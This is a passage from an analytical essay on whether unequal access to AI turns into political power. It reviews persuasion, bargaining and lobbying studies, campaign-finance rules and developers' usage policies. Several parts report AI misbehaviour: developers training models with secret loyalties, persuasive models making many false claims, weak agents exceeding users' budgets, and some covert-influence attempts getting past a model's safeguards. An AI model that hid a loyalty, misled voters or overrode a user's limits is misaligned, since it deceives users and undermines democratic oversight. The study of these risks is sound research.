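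Sharp and colleagues point out that a weaker party may lose through many small disadvantages, even if a court could not identify a single wrong. For example, one side's agents might find slightly better arguments in each of 500 conversations with legislators' staff, without any single conversation being improper.

The difference in public records between money and AI makes it easier to turn bought AI access into political power, but the difference is smaller than it may look. Wealthy donors hide some of their spending behind non-profit groups, and human strategists also give advice in private. Hosted AI can leave a better record than a human adviser, because the developer may keep a log of every request. A court could order the developer to produce the log, if it still existed and somebody knew to ask for it. An open-weight model running on the user's own computer gives outsiders no such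 record.

### A lead in capability expires

A donor who saves $1 million for an election two years away will still be able to buy about as much advertising with it, if interest keeps up with inflation. A lead in AI can't be saved this way because other developers catch up, and open-weight models have recently done so within months. A donor who gets the best model just after an election may have lost the advantage by the next one.

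A temporary lead in AI capability is harder to convert into political power, although a few months' lead can still decide an election or a tax law. Anyone who has one therefore has a reason to use it immediately, when opponents and officials have had the least time to learn what the new model can do.

A developer's own lead may not expire at all. Stead and Hobbs warn that a company's lead could reinforce itself. The company might use its best model to develop a better one and stay ahead of everyone who waits for the public release.

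### One system can serve many purposes

A company can't spend the same million dollars on both lobbyists and engineers. Similarly, its AI agents can't spend the same hour both designing engines and writing to legislators. Money is also more flexible than AI in some ways. A company can use it to rent a hall or buy television time, while an agent without a budget can do neither.

AI is much more flexible than a human workforce. Few engine designers could write 10,000 persuasive letters to legislators on a Friday evening, and many would refuse. A thousand AI agents could do it after one new instruction. If a company pays a flat rate for its agents and has no engineering work for them at the weekend, the letters might cost it nothing extra. One model can also help with law, statistics and advertising, so the company doesn't have to find a specialist in each.

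Firms that already use a lot of AI in their ordinary business can more easily turn it into political power. They don't have to decide to invest in political influence, because they have already paid for most of what they need. The developer has an even greater advantage, because it can run copies of its model for millions of customers and its own lobbyists at once, as long as it has enough chips.

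But agents don't automatically supply political judgement. Sharp and colleagues point out that results also depend on what users know, how well they supervise their agents and how they fit agents into their work. A manufacturer that sets its agents to persuade the wrong committee can hire someone who knows the legislature, but a residents' group may be unable to afford that. AI and money therefore often increase each other's value, and people with plenty of both gain the most.

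### Access and control

In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg argues that people with superintelligent agents will keep one another in check. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long argued for AI that no single organisation controls, shares this aim but thinks Meta's plan would not achieve it, according to Shimabukuro. He argues that a balance of power among a system's users is different from a balance of power over the system. He calls Meta's plan "home ownership in a company town" because if everyone's agent runs on Meta's computers and under its licences, people get access but Meta keeps the power.

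Daly makes a similar complaint and adds that one company would also write the rules, send out the updates and sell the devices. Goertzel also points out that Meta makes exceptions to "everyone", because it accepts export controls and privileged access for American defence and intelligence agencies.

Zuckerberg could reply that Meta does give away some control. On the day he published the essay, Meta also released two models with open weights, one of them small enough to run on a personal computer. Once people have downloaded a model, Meta can't withdraw it, change it or watch how they use it. But a model that small is weaker than the best hosted ones, and Goodman argues that whoever owns the chips keeps power over anyone who needs them to run a larger model. Most people would therefore have access to a strong model but control only a weak one.

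Goertzel still separates access from power a little too sharply. Stead and Hobbs, following the sociologist Max Weber, define power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants, even when others resist. A donor who defeats a bill with the help of a hosted model has power in this sense. But she has it only while the developer allows it, and she probably can't use it against the developer.

The table compares money with three ways of having AI.

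| | Money | Hosted access to a frontier model | An open-weight model on one's own chips | Control of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take it away | A court or government | The developer, or a government that orders it to | Whoever can seize the chips | A government |
| Who can see how the holder uses it | Banks, and the public where the law requires disclosure | Usually the developer | Nobody, unless the user shares it | The developer's staff |
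| How long an advantage lasts | Until the holder spends it or others match it | Until others get an equally good model | No lead in quality, because others can download the same model | Until a competitor catches up |

Control may also let a developer influence people through their own AI agents. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about secret loyalties, where a developer trains a model to serve the developer's interests without its users' knowledge. Two rival candidates might then both get advice that slightly favoured the developer's preferred policy on AI. The developer would be taking a large risk, since an employee or an outside tester might expose it and customers would leave. But no ordinary donor could influence both campaigns this way, however much they gave.

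### One candidate gets cash and the other a better model

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally talented candidates for the same seat, and each has $2 million. A supporter gives Ana another $2 million, while an AI developer gives Ben a year's sole use of a model clearly stronger than any other. Assume both gifts are legal.

Ana can spend her gift on organisers, more advertisements and the best AI on sale. Her campaign has to report the gift, so Ben can criticise it or use it to raise money from his own supporters. Ben's model might find a contradiction in Ana's voting record, test hundreds of answers before a debate and predict which voters are worth a visit. Ana may not know that he has it, and she can't buy anything as good for a year.

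It isn't obvious who has the greater advantage. Ben still needs money to act on the advice, because knowing which voters to visit helps little if he can't pay organisers to visit them. If his campaign had only $20,000, he would probably have preferred the cash to the advice. If it had $2 million, he could already run a full campaign, so good advice might be worth more to him than extra advertisements.

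The example shows that the two advantages need different remedies. If the developer let both candidates use the model, Ana would still have $2 million more than Ben. If someone gave Ben $2 million instead, he would match Ana's money and still have the only copy of the model. Limits on money would be enough only if the developer sold the model to any campaign at a price both candidates could afford. If it sold Ben the sole use of the model, even at a fair price, Ana could no longer buy it.

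Under Rawls's standard, both gifts are unfair because equally able and motivated candidates no longer have similar chances. One candidate benefits from a donor's wealth and the other from a developer's favour, neither of which has anything to do with how well they would govern.

### A donor whose AI staff the supplier can recall

Suppose a rich investor wants her state to tax data centres. She rents 2,000 agents from one AI developer to study the state budget, draft the bill and prepare arguments for each legislator. Halfway through the session, the developer realises how much tax it would pay and ends her contract.

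She keeps the agents' finished work, including the draft bill and the list of sympathetic legislators. But when opponents propose an amendment the next day, she has no agents to analyse it. If she had hired 200 people instead, some might have resigned, but the developer couldn't have taken them all away overnight.

The developer may never need to end a contract. If the investor expects to lose access for supporting a tax on data centres, she may campaign for better parks instead. The developer then avoids a tax without hiring a lobbyist or making a threat. Lindblom thought businesses influence governments that depend on them for jobs in much the same way. The investor's access is still valuable, but mainly for causes the developer supports or doesn't care about.

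She can partly protect herself by negotiating a notice period, dividing the work between two developers, or keeping an open-weight model on her own chips as a reserve. Competition would help her if the developers had different interests, but it would help less with this tax because all of them would have to pay it.

Losing access to agents would do more harm to a group with less money. Sharp and colleagues expect people with few alternatives to depend more on agents and so to suffer more when the service fails. The investor can hire human researchers if she loses her agents, but a tenants' association that relied on one cheap agent might have to stop its campaign.

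### The older case of lawyers

People have long bought a capability that others lack by hiring better lawyers. Like an AI agent, a lawyer pursues a client's goals on the client's behalf, often in private. In a New York City housing court experiment published by Carroll Seron and colleagues in 2001, researchers offered free legal help to randomly chosen poor tenants. Those tenants were considerably less likely than the others to have eviction judgments against them.

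Sharp and colleagues ask whether to judge inequality in AI agents by the same standard as inequality in legal or financial advice, which societies largely tolerate. But that existing inequality may itself be unjust. Frederick Wilmot-Smith argues in *Equal Justice* (2019) that nobody would accept a law that made a person's risk of wrongful conviction depend on wealth, yet a market in lawyers can have that effect. He thinks people should share the benefits and burdens of a legal system equally, and that this may require limiting the market in legal services. If he is right, unequal access to lawyers is a reason to worry about unequal access to AI rather than to accept it.

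Marc Galanter showed in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that people who go to court often have advantages beyond better lawyers. He distinguished repeat players, such as a landlord with hundreds of eviction cases, from one-shotters, such as a tenant who goes to court once. The landlord can write the standard lease, get to know the court's staff and accept a loss in one case because he will win others. He can also settle cases that might set a precedent against him and fight those that might set one in his favor.

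AI could give the tenant some of the expertise of a repeat player. A good agent can read the lease and explain how the local court usually treats such cases. It can't give her hundreds of cases to spread her losses across, or a reason to care about a precedent that will matter only after she has moved out. A company that lobbies every year has a similar advantage in politics, because it can give up one clause in return for help with the next bill. Equal access to AI would therefore reduce the repeat player's advantage without removing it.

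AI also differs from lawyers in ways that could make inequality either smaller or larger. The best lawyer in a city has limited hours and can't represent both the landlord and the tenant in the same case. One model can work for both, so the tenant could get advice as good as the landlord's. But the landlord could also run a thousand copies of the model and get far more work done than one lawyer could do.

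Lawyers also have professional duties. They may not knowingly mislead a court, and they can lose their licence for betraying a client's secrets. In England, the "cab-rank rule" generally requires barristers, who represent clients in court, to take cases within their expertise if they are free and the client will pay a proper fee, even if they dislike the client. An AI developer generally has no such duty to serve a campaign whose politics it opposes.

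A court also gives the weaker side protections that politics often lacks. The tenant's lawyer can hear and answer the landlord's arguments in front of a judge who has a duty to be impartial. When a company's agents prepare a private briefing for a legislator, the people who would object may never learn what it contained.

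## Evidence on whether better AI brings political influence

Suppose the company with 40 warehouses rents a better AI model than the workers' union can get, and uses it to fight the bill on longer breaks. The better model gives the company more influence only if AI changes what voters or officials do, the company's model changes it more than the union's does, and the company keeps some of that lead after the union's AI has responded.

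Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. For example, if every chatbot persuaded voters equally well, AI could change how campaigns work without giving the company any advantage over the union.

### Chatbots can change opinions

The first claim has the most evidence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Each model argued for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group, and by about 15 points among people who had started out opposed. A month after talking to OpenAI's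 GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

In a study published in Nature, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans each talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier elections. It reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 1.5 points, while *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* (Science in Poland) gives 2.3. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points. About a third of the American effect remained a month later (Vargiu and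 Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

A Trump supporter who rates Harris four points higher than before will usually still vote for Trump. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that conversations with chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), so a campaign that hid its chatbot's purpose might get different results.

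### AI against champion debaters

A campaign could already hire skilled people to do this work, so it matters whether AI does it better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial models with several groups of human persuaders. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's agreement, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

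| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Eight hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 |
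| AI held to a debater's speed and length | None | About 9.7 |
| AI | None | About 13 |

The AI won mainly because it wrote faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive a group was.

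This comparison probably overstates a little how persuasive the AI is relative to people. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters couldn't use passages they had written beforehand. The participants also didn't know their persuaders, and people may respond differently to a friend or a local councillor.

AI can also persuade people to give money. In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They were encouraged to donate by either an AI or canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI by about 21p. The donations came from a small bonus participants had just received, so the result may not carry over to a monthly direct debit.

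Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. A party would therefore gain little in a November election from conversations in January, unless it repeated them.

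### Getting people to act, and getting them to listen

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and methods that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. Filling a conversation with facts about the issue changed opinions most but increased signing least. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause.

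A union with 10,000 sympathetic members might therefore gain more from AI than a company that has to convert its opponents. Small charities might also gain, because few could afford the £140 an hour that the researchers paid their canvassers, and the AI that outperformed those canvassers was a commercial model.

In all these studies, researchers paid the participants. A campaign has to find voters who will discuss housing policy with a chatbot for ten minutes without pay. David Rand, a senior author of both the Science and Nature papers, calls this a high bar. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters, 2% of them stay for a full conversation, and one in 20 of those changes their vote. The campaign gains 100 votes. Doubling either the share who stay or the share who change their vote would add another 100, but a better model directly helps only with changing votes.

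### A bigger model or better training

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the best evidence on whether stronger models persuade more. Developers train their models in different ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size, so the researchers gave the same final training to open-weight models of very different sizes. Among these models, a tenfold increase in the computing used for the original training added about 1.8 points of persuasion, compared with about 1.6 across all the models in the study.

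A campaign with the smaller model could make up for this advantage by holding more conversations. If the average conversation moves people by 9.4 points, it would need about 17% more conversations to match the total effect, assuming it could find the extra people and they would be as easy to persuade.

Among the commercial models, size made no reliable difference, and the final training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

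They also trained models specifically to persuade. They used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to build a second AI that predicted how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the second AI picked the most promising. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.6 points to the commercial models.

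These results suggest that a lead in general capability is less valuable for persuasion than it might seem. A campaign with a small budget could train a free model to be about as persuasive as a far more expensive one. But it would need thousands of conversations with a record of whether each person changed their mind, and a company that runs a popular chatbot is better placed to collect them. So the scarce advantage may be this data rather than the largest model.

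The number of claims also matters, and cheap models can produce many claims quickly too. Their claims may be less accurate, since larger models made fewer false claims than smaller ones with the same final training. But the settings that made AI most persuasive also made it less truthful, and about 30% of its claims in those settings were inaccurate. In the debater study, participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up. A campaign with a careless model might therefore lose little from its errors in private chats with voters, but it would lose more in a briefing for a legislator whose staff check the figures.

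The petition experiments found broadly similar results across several leading models. A smaller American paper raises doubts about whether sophisticated use of AI helps at all. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages tailored to the reader, and messages that drew the reader into an exchange, were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the British researchers' experiments, tailoring also added less than half a point, but conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Their sample was much larger, so their result on conversation deserves more weight.

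None of these experiments tested a commercial model that only one side could use, such as the one the developer lent to Ben. They also tested conversations with voters, where extra intelligence may not help much. Once a model can produce dozens of relevant claims in ten minutes, a more intelligent one may have little left to improve. A small advantage in these conversations doesn't rule out a large one in political strategy, where the quality of the model could matter much more for tasks such as finding the weakest clause in a 900-page bill or predicting which three legislators might change sides.

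### When both sides use AI

The persuasion experiments paired one persuader with one person, and nobody argued the other side. In a real campaign, the same voter might hear from both sides. If the two effects simply cancelled out, a model that moved people by 11 points would have a net effect of 2 points against one that moved them by 9. Its advantage over an opponent without AI would be much larger. But the effects may not simply subtract, because people might keep the first opinion they form or stop listening to both sides.

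In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI debaters argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgments. This is encouraging for contests where both sides have equally good AI. But the questions had correct answers that the debaters could support with quotations, and many political questions don't.

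Bargaining is the one area where researchers have compared strong and weak AI in direct competition. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. Each agent had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy and how their agents should behave. The agents then advertised, haggled and agreed on prices without consulting anyone.

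Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees didn't know about this difference. At the end, they exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

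The same person completed about two more deals with Opus, the stronger model, than with Haiku. In the two mixed markets, 44 items sold once through each model, and Opus got an average of $3.64 more per item. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more for the same item, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each advantage was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20.

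Employees with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. Employees rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the average was 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. Chance could easily produce that split. But a sample of 28 is also too small to show that people can't tell the difference, and some may not have cared about two or three dollars.

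Employees couldn't make up for a weak model with better instructions either. Some told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on prices, once Anthropic accounted for these sellers' higher asking prices.

Anthropic calls the project a pilot, and its participants were volunteers who worked together at an AI company. The mixed markets were also simulations, and nobody exchanged goods based on their results. But the random assignment makes it likely that the model caused most of the difference. Both models were on sale at the time, so the experiment is more like someone on today's free plan competing with a subscriber than a subscriber competing with someone who has an unreleased model.

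Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a similar pattern in a simulated market. Agents running on nine different models bargained over phones, cars and houses, using real retail prices. Compared with deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, prices were on average about 9.5% lower when a weaker model was selling and up to 2% higher when a weaker model was buying. Weak agents also disobeyed their users more often. One small model agreed to exceed its user's budget in almost 12% of cases, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1.

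The percentages are hard to generalize from because they come from 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed. The average price in those negotiations was more than $1.4 million, so a few expensive houses probably dominate the result. Zhu and colleagues also estimated the sellers' costs by asking another AI model.

Both studies found that the side with the better agent can keep its advantage when the other side also has an agent. This supports the worry about agents negotiating the wording of a bill directly with each other. Suppose the warehouse company and the union let their agents settle the length of the new breaks, starting from 10 minutes and 30 minutes. The union might end up with 18 minutes instead of 20, and its members might think that was a fair compromise.

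But the advantage could be smaller in politics than in a sale, because a legislator can reject the compromise and journalists can ask the union why it accepted 18 minutes. It could also be larger, because a buyer who overpays for a bike loses a few dollars once, while a law applies to every warehouse worker in the state until someone changes it.

### Letters to legislators and public comments

Officials are harder to study than volunteers, and some of the best evidence about them comes from older models. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 US state legislators for *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023). People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, wrote the others. Legislators replied to the AI-written emails only about two percentage points less often than to the human-written ones.

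This shows that AI can get officials' attention, but also suggests a campaign doesn't need a frontier model to do it. GPT-3 is far weaker than the free chatbots of 2026, yet it did almost as well as human writers. A better model might still write a letter that changes a legislator's mind, but the experiment couldn't show this because it counted replies, not votes.

Public consultations have a similar weakness. In 2019, Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used GPT-2, an even older model, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments the government's website received. In a test, people did no better than chance at telling them from genuine ones. Weiss told the officials and withdrew the comments, so his experiment doesn't show what effect they would have had.

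In June 2025, the board that regulates air quality around Los Angeles voted 7 to 5 against rules meant to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules through CiviClick, a company that sells AI tools for advocacy. The vote was close enough that the comments could have changed the result, but businesses also lobbied against the rules in more traditional ways, so it is unclear whether they did. The case also involves no obvious gap in access to AI, since supporters of the rules could have paid for a similar service.

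In all three cases the sender's main advantage was volume, which will probably matter less once every interest group can send 20,000 letters. Officials may then give more weight to letters with new evidence, or to people they already know. A stronger model could help with the evidence, but a preference for people they know would favour established lobbyists, with or without AI.

### The 2026 elections

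In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that by 2026 political campaigns and covert influence operations were using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. One of their sources is a case study by the company Convos of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. A company's account of its own campaign work is weak evidence of how many votes that work changed, because the company has an incentive to publicise its successes and leave out its failures.

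The AI industry's political spending is much better documented, but the records don't show whether Leading the Future or Public First used a better model than its opponents, or whether a better model would have made a difference.

### From better access to a changed law

None of the studies described here links unequal access to AI to a law, a regulation or an election result. The persuasion experiments show that AI can change opinions for a while, and that a stronger model probably helps a little. The bargaining experiments show that a better agent can beat a worse one, but they cover only buying and selling.

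Researchers could test whether better AI brings political influence by adapting Kalla and Broockman's experiment on donors. They could recruit advocacy groups with similar aims, randomly give half of them a better model for a year, and record which groups got meetings, amendments and votes. The effects might well be too small for such a study to detect. Suppose the better model raised the share of offices that granted a meeting from 10% to 12.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 5,000 offices, half approached by groups with the better model and half by groups without it. Congress has only 535 voting members. The 50 state legislatures have about 7,400 members in total, but the groups would have to approach about two-thirds of them. Effects on amendments and votes would be even harder to study, because many other things influence them and each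 legislature passes a limited number of laws a year.

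## Rules that would keep bought access out of politics

Legislators may have to decide what to do about political AI before researchers can measure how much a better model helps. A rule that is easy to carry out and has few side effects can be worth having even if the advantage turns out to be small, but one that restricts what people may say or buy needs better evidence.

### When a discount is a donation

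US federal law bars corporations from giving candidates money or "anything of value", which includes services provided below their usual price. Free AI seems clearly to fall under this ban, but the Federal Election Commission has allowed free or cheap services that protect campaigns from hackers.

Microsoft wanted to offer free extra security to candidates, parties and other customers whom hackers were likely to attack during an election. The Federal Election Commission's *Advisory Opinion 2018-11* (2018) allowed the offer because Microsoft had business reasons for it. A successful attack would have damaged the company's reputation, and it expected to collect valuable data on threats. Microsoft also made the offer regardless of party. A desire for publicity or goodwill would not have been enough.

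In 2019, Area 1 Security, which blocked fraudulent emails, asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) whether it could offer campaigns a free or cheap service. One draft reply, the FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2019-07, Draft B* (2019), called this a substantial departure from the company's ordinary business. The commissioners discussed the request without voting, and the company withdrew it the next day, according to the FEC's *AOR 2019-07* (2019). The company then asked whether it could offer campaigns the price it already offered charities and start-ups, which was at most $1,337 a year. The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2019-12* (2019) approved this because campaigns would get the same terms as similar customers outside politics.

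The same test would work for AI. A developer could offer a campaign the free plan that everyone gets, or a discount open to any small organisation. It could not give Ben, the candidate in the earlier example, a year's use of its unreleased model, because no ordinary customer can have it. Since a corporation may not give a federal candidate anything, officials would only have to show that the year's use was worth more than Ben paid, without setting an exact price.

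A developer might reply, as Area 1 did, that it learns a lot from campaigns' use of its product. Campaign Legal Center's *Comments on Advisory Opinion Request 2018-11, Draft A* (2018) warned that a loosely worded ruling could let corporations secretly give campaigns free goods. The group, which wants stronger enforcement of campaign finance law, also pointed out that technology companies were offering cheap services to legislators who could regulate them, as Roll Call's *Campaigns, Parties Can Accept Free Service From Microsoft, FEC Says* (2018) reported. The commission could prevent this by limiting the exception to security, since blocking a fraudulent email doesn't win votes the way a good strategist might.

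The ban also leaves a developer free to lend a thousand agents to a super PAC, since corporations may give to super PACs without limit. Parties may be another way around the ban. The Alaska Democratic Party's *Request for Advisory Opinion Regarding Effect of NRSC v. FEC* (2026) argues that the Supreme Court's June ruling on party spending also ended Alaska's limits on parties' in-kind support for candidates. If so, a party there could buy agents with its donors' money and lend its candidates as many as it liked.

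The rule leaves honest campaigns unsure which free or discounted services they can accept. Area 1's lawyer told CyberScoop that the ruling was "not carte blanche" for free services from every security company. Campaigns & Elections' *Can Free Vendors Really Meet 2020 Cybersecurity Demands?* reported advice to be wary of discounts that no ruling covered.

A developer could not get a ruling on AI from the Federal Election Commission today, because the commission needs four members to act and has had too few since May 2025. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) found that it could not investigate, fine anyone or issue formal guidance, and that its backlog had grown from 154 to 307 cases in a year. It still had no quorum in December, according to Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026).

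### Equal terms for rival candidates

American broadcasting law goes further than a ban on gifts. A radio or television station that lets one candidate use its airtime must offer the same opportunity to the others running for that office, with exceptions for news programmes. In the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, the station also may not charge candidates more than its lowest rate for a similar slot.

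An AI version would require a developer that supplied a model to one candidate to offer it to the others on the same day, at the lowest price any comparable customer pays. Ana could then have used the same model as Ben. The price rule would also let campaigns benefit from the discounts that large customers can negotiate. If a developer charged the public $50 per million tokens and its largest customer $30, a campaign with $30,000 could buy a billion tokens instead of 600 million.

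A city election may have a dozen candidates, and a developer with few spare chips would need a way to decide which of them qualify for access. It could borrow a test from the Federal Election Commission's *AO 2018-12* (2019), which let the non-profit Defending Digital Campaigns give candidates free or cheap cybersecurity. Candidates for the House of Representatives qualified if they had raised $50,000 or had reached the general-election ballot. The ballot condition matters because a test based only on money would exclude the candidates who most need cheap AI. The non-profit also had to publish all its donations. The commission tied its approval to the threat from foreign hackers, but even so, Campaign Legal Center's *Comments on Advisory Opinion Request 2018-12, Draft A* (2018) objected that the draft bent the law to reach a good result. Congress would do better to write an equal-terms rule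 specifically for AI.

Equal prices don't give candidates equal budgets. A developer could also supply a supposedly independent committee instead of a candidate, so the rule would have to cover committees. The rule should not depend on one technology, because political advertising can move to media it doesn't cover. Broadcasting rules generally don't apply to streaming television, for example, and Campaign Legal Center (2025) cited a forecast that streaming would attract about $2.9 billion in political advertising in the 2026 election cycle.

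### Who sent the letter, and who paid for it

Professional lobbyists in Washington already have to report their clients, their fees and the issues they work on. A disclosure rule for AI could also require them to report whether they used a model the public couldn't buy. Anyone who organised comments on a proposed regulation could be required to state who paid, how many comments they arranged and whether a real person approved each one.

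A label saying only that AI helped write a letter would be much less useful. Officials might discount honest letters along with fake ones, and the label would mean little once most people used AI to write. Fraud also doesn't require advanced AI. In 2021, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments submitted to a 2017 federal consultation on internet regulation were fake. Broadband companies had paid for millions of them, and a college student had used automated software to send 7.7 million opposing the companies' position.

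An agency can look for invented people without detecting AI, by trying to contact a random sample of commenters. If a tenth of 20,000 comments come from people who don't exist, the chance that a sample of 50 includes no fakes is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Trying to contact those 50 would take an official a few days.

Sponsors are harder to check. In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint alleging that two super PACs in the Leading the Future network had paid suppliers through shell companies to hide what they were buying (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). A disclosure rule would therefore have to require the final supplier's name. It would still miss private advice, because a lobbyist can ask a model which legislator to visit first without sending anyone a message. The paperwork could also discourage small groups, so the rule might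 apply only to people who organise more than, say, 1,000 messages.

### What developers already forbid

OpenAI has the strictest policy of the large developers. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid political campaigning and lobbying. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as creating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The restrictions apply to every user. They forbid using OpenAI's services to run a public campaign chatbot, decide which voter should get which message or write different messages for different groups of voters, even if a person reviews the messages before sending them.

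Campaigns may still use the models for research, planning, data analysis and speeches that a person will deliver. OpenAI therefore restricts mass persuasion, where a stronger model added little in the experiments, and mostly permits strategy, where it might add much more. The policy is better suited to protecting voters from mass messaging than to keeping candidates equal.

Anthropic started with a similar ban and then relaxed it. In June 2024, it barred users from promoting a candidate, party or issue and from lobbying officials. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that this had also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. The current *Usage Policy* permits open campaigning but forbids hiding who is sponsoring a message and sending mass automated messages to voters or officials "that conceal their artificial origin". In the 2025 update, Anthropic also promised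 to restrict voter targeting, but the current policy has no separate rule against it.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) doesn't ban campaigning either. It forbids "misleading claims related to governmental or democratic processes" and passing off AI content as entirely human work, when either is meant to deceive. Meta barred political advertisers from its AI advertising tools in 2023 (Combs, 2023, *Facebook parent Meta bans political campaigns from using generative AI advertising tools*). People who download Llama 4, one of Meta's older open-weight models, have to accept the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which includes a promise not to "violate the law or others' rights", but Meta can't see what they do with the model on their own computers.

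| Developer | Bulk campaign messages openly labelled as AI | Bulk messages that hide their AI origin | Private strategy advice for a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned | Banned | Mostly allowed |
| Anthropic | Allowed if the sponsor is open about paying | Banned | Allowed |
| Google | Allowed | Banned if they falsely claim a human author | Allowed |

A written ban works only as well as it is enforced. Mozilla Foundation's *Open Source Research & Investigations* describes a test of an earlier OpenAI ban in which an ordinary subscriber produced personalised campaign advertisements in about five minutes. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time in simulated attempts to run covert influence operations. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would succeed at least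 once about 71% of the time. Anthropic might notice the repeated attempts and close the account, and it says it does additional monitoring once people use the model.

These bans also give developers a good deal of power. OpenAI can grant partners exceptions case by case. Its president helped fund Leading the Future, so a candidate who wants stricter AI laws may not trust the company to judge whether her campaign has broken its rules. Users can appeal, but OpenAI decides the appeals itself, and its decision might come after the election.

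### Models that refuse to help with a coup

Some refusals by AI models are meant to prevent coups, a far more serious danger than campaign advertising. If AI replaced soldiers and officials who might have disobeyed a coup's leaders, models that refused to take part could restore some of the lost protection.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document describing how the model should think and behave. Under it, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether those seeking power are using a process widely recognised as fair, such as an election, whether courts and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

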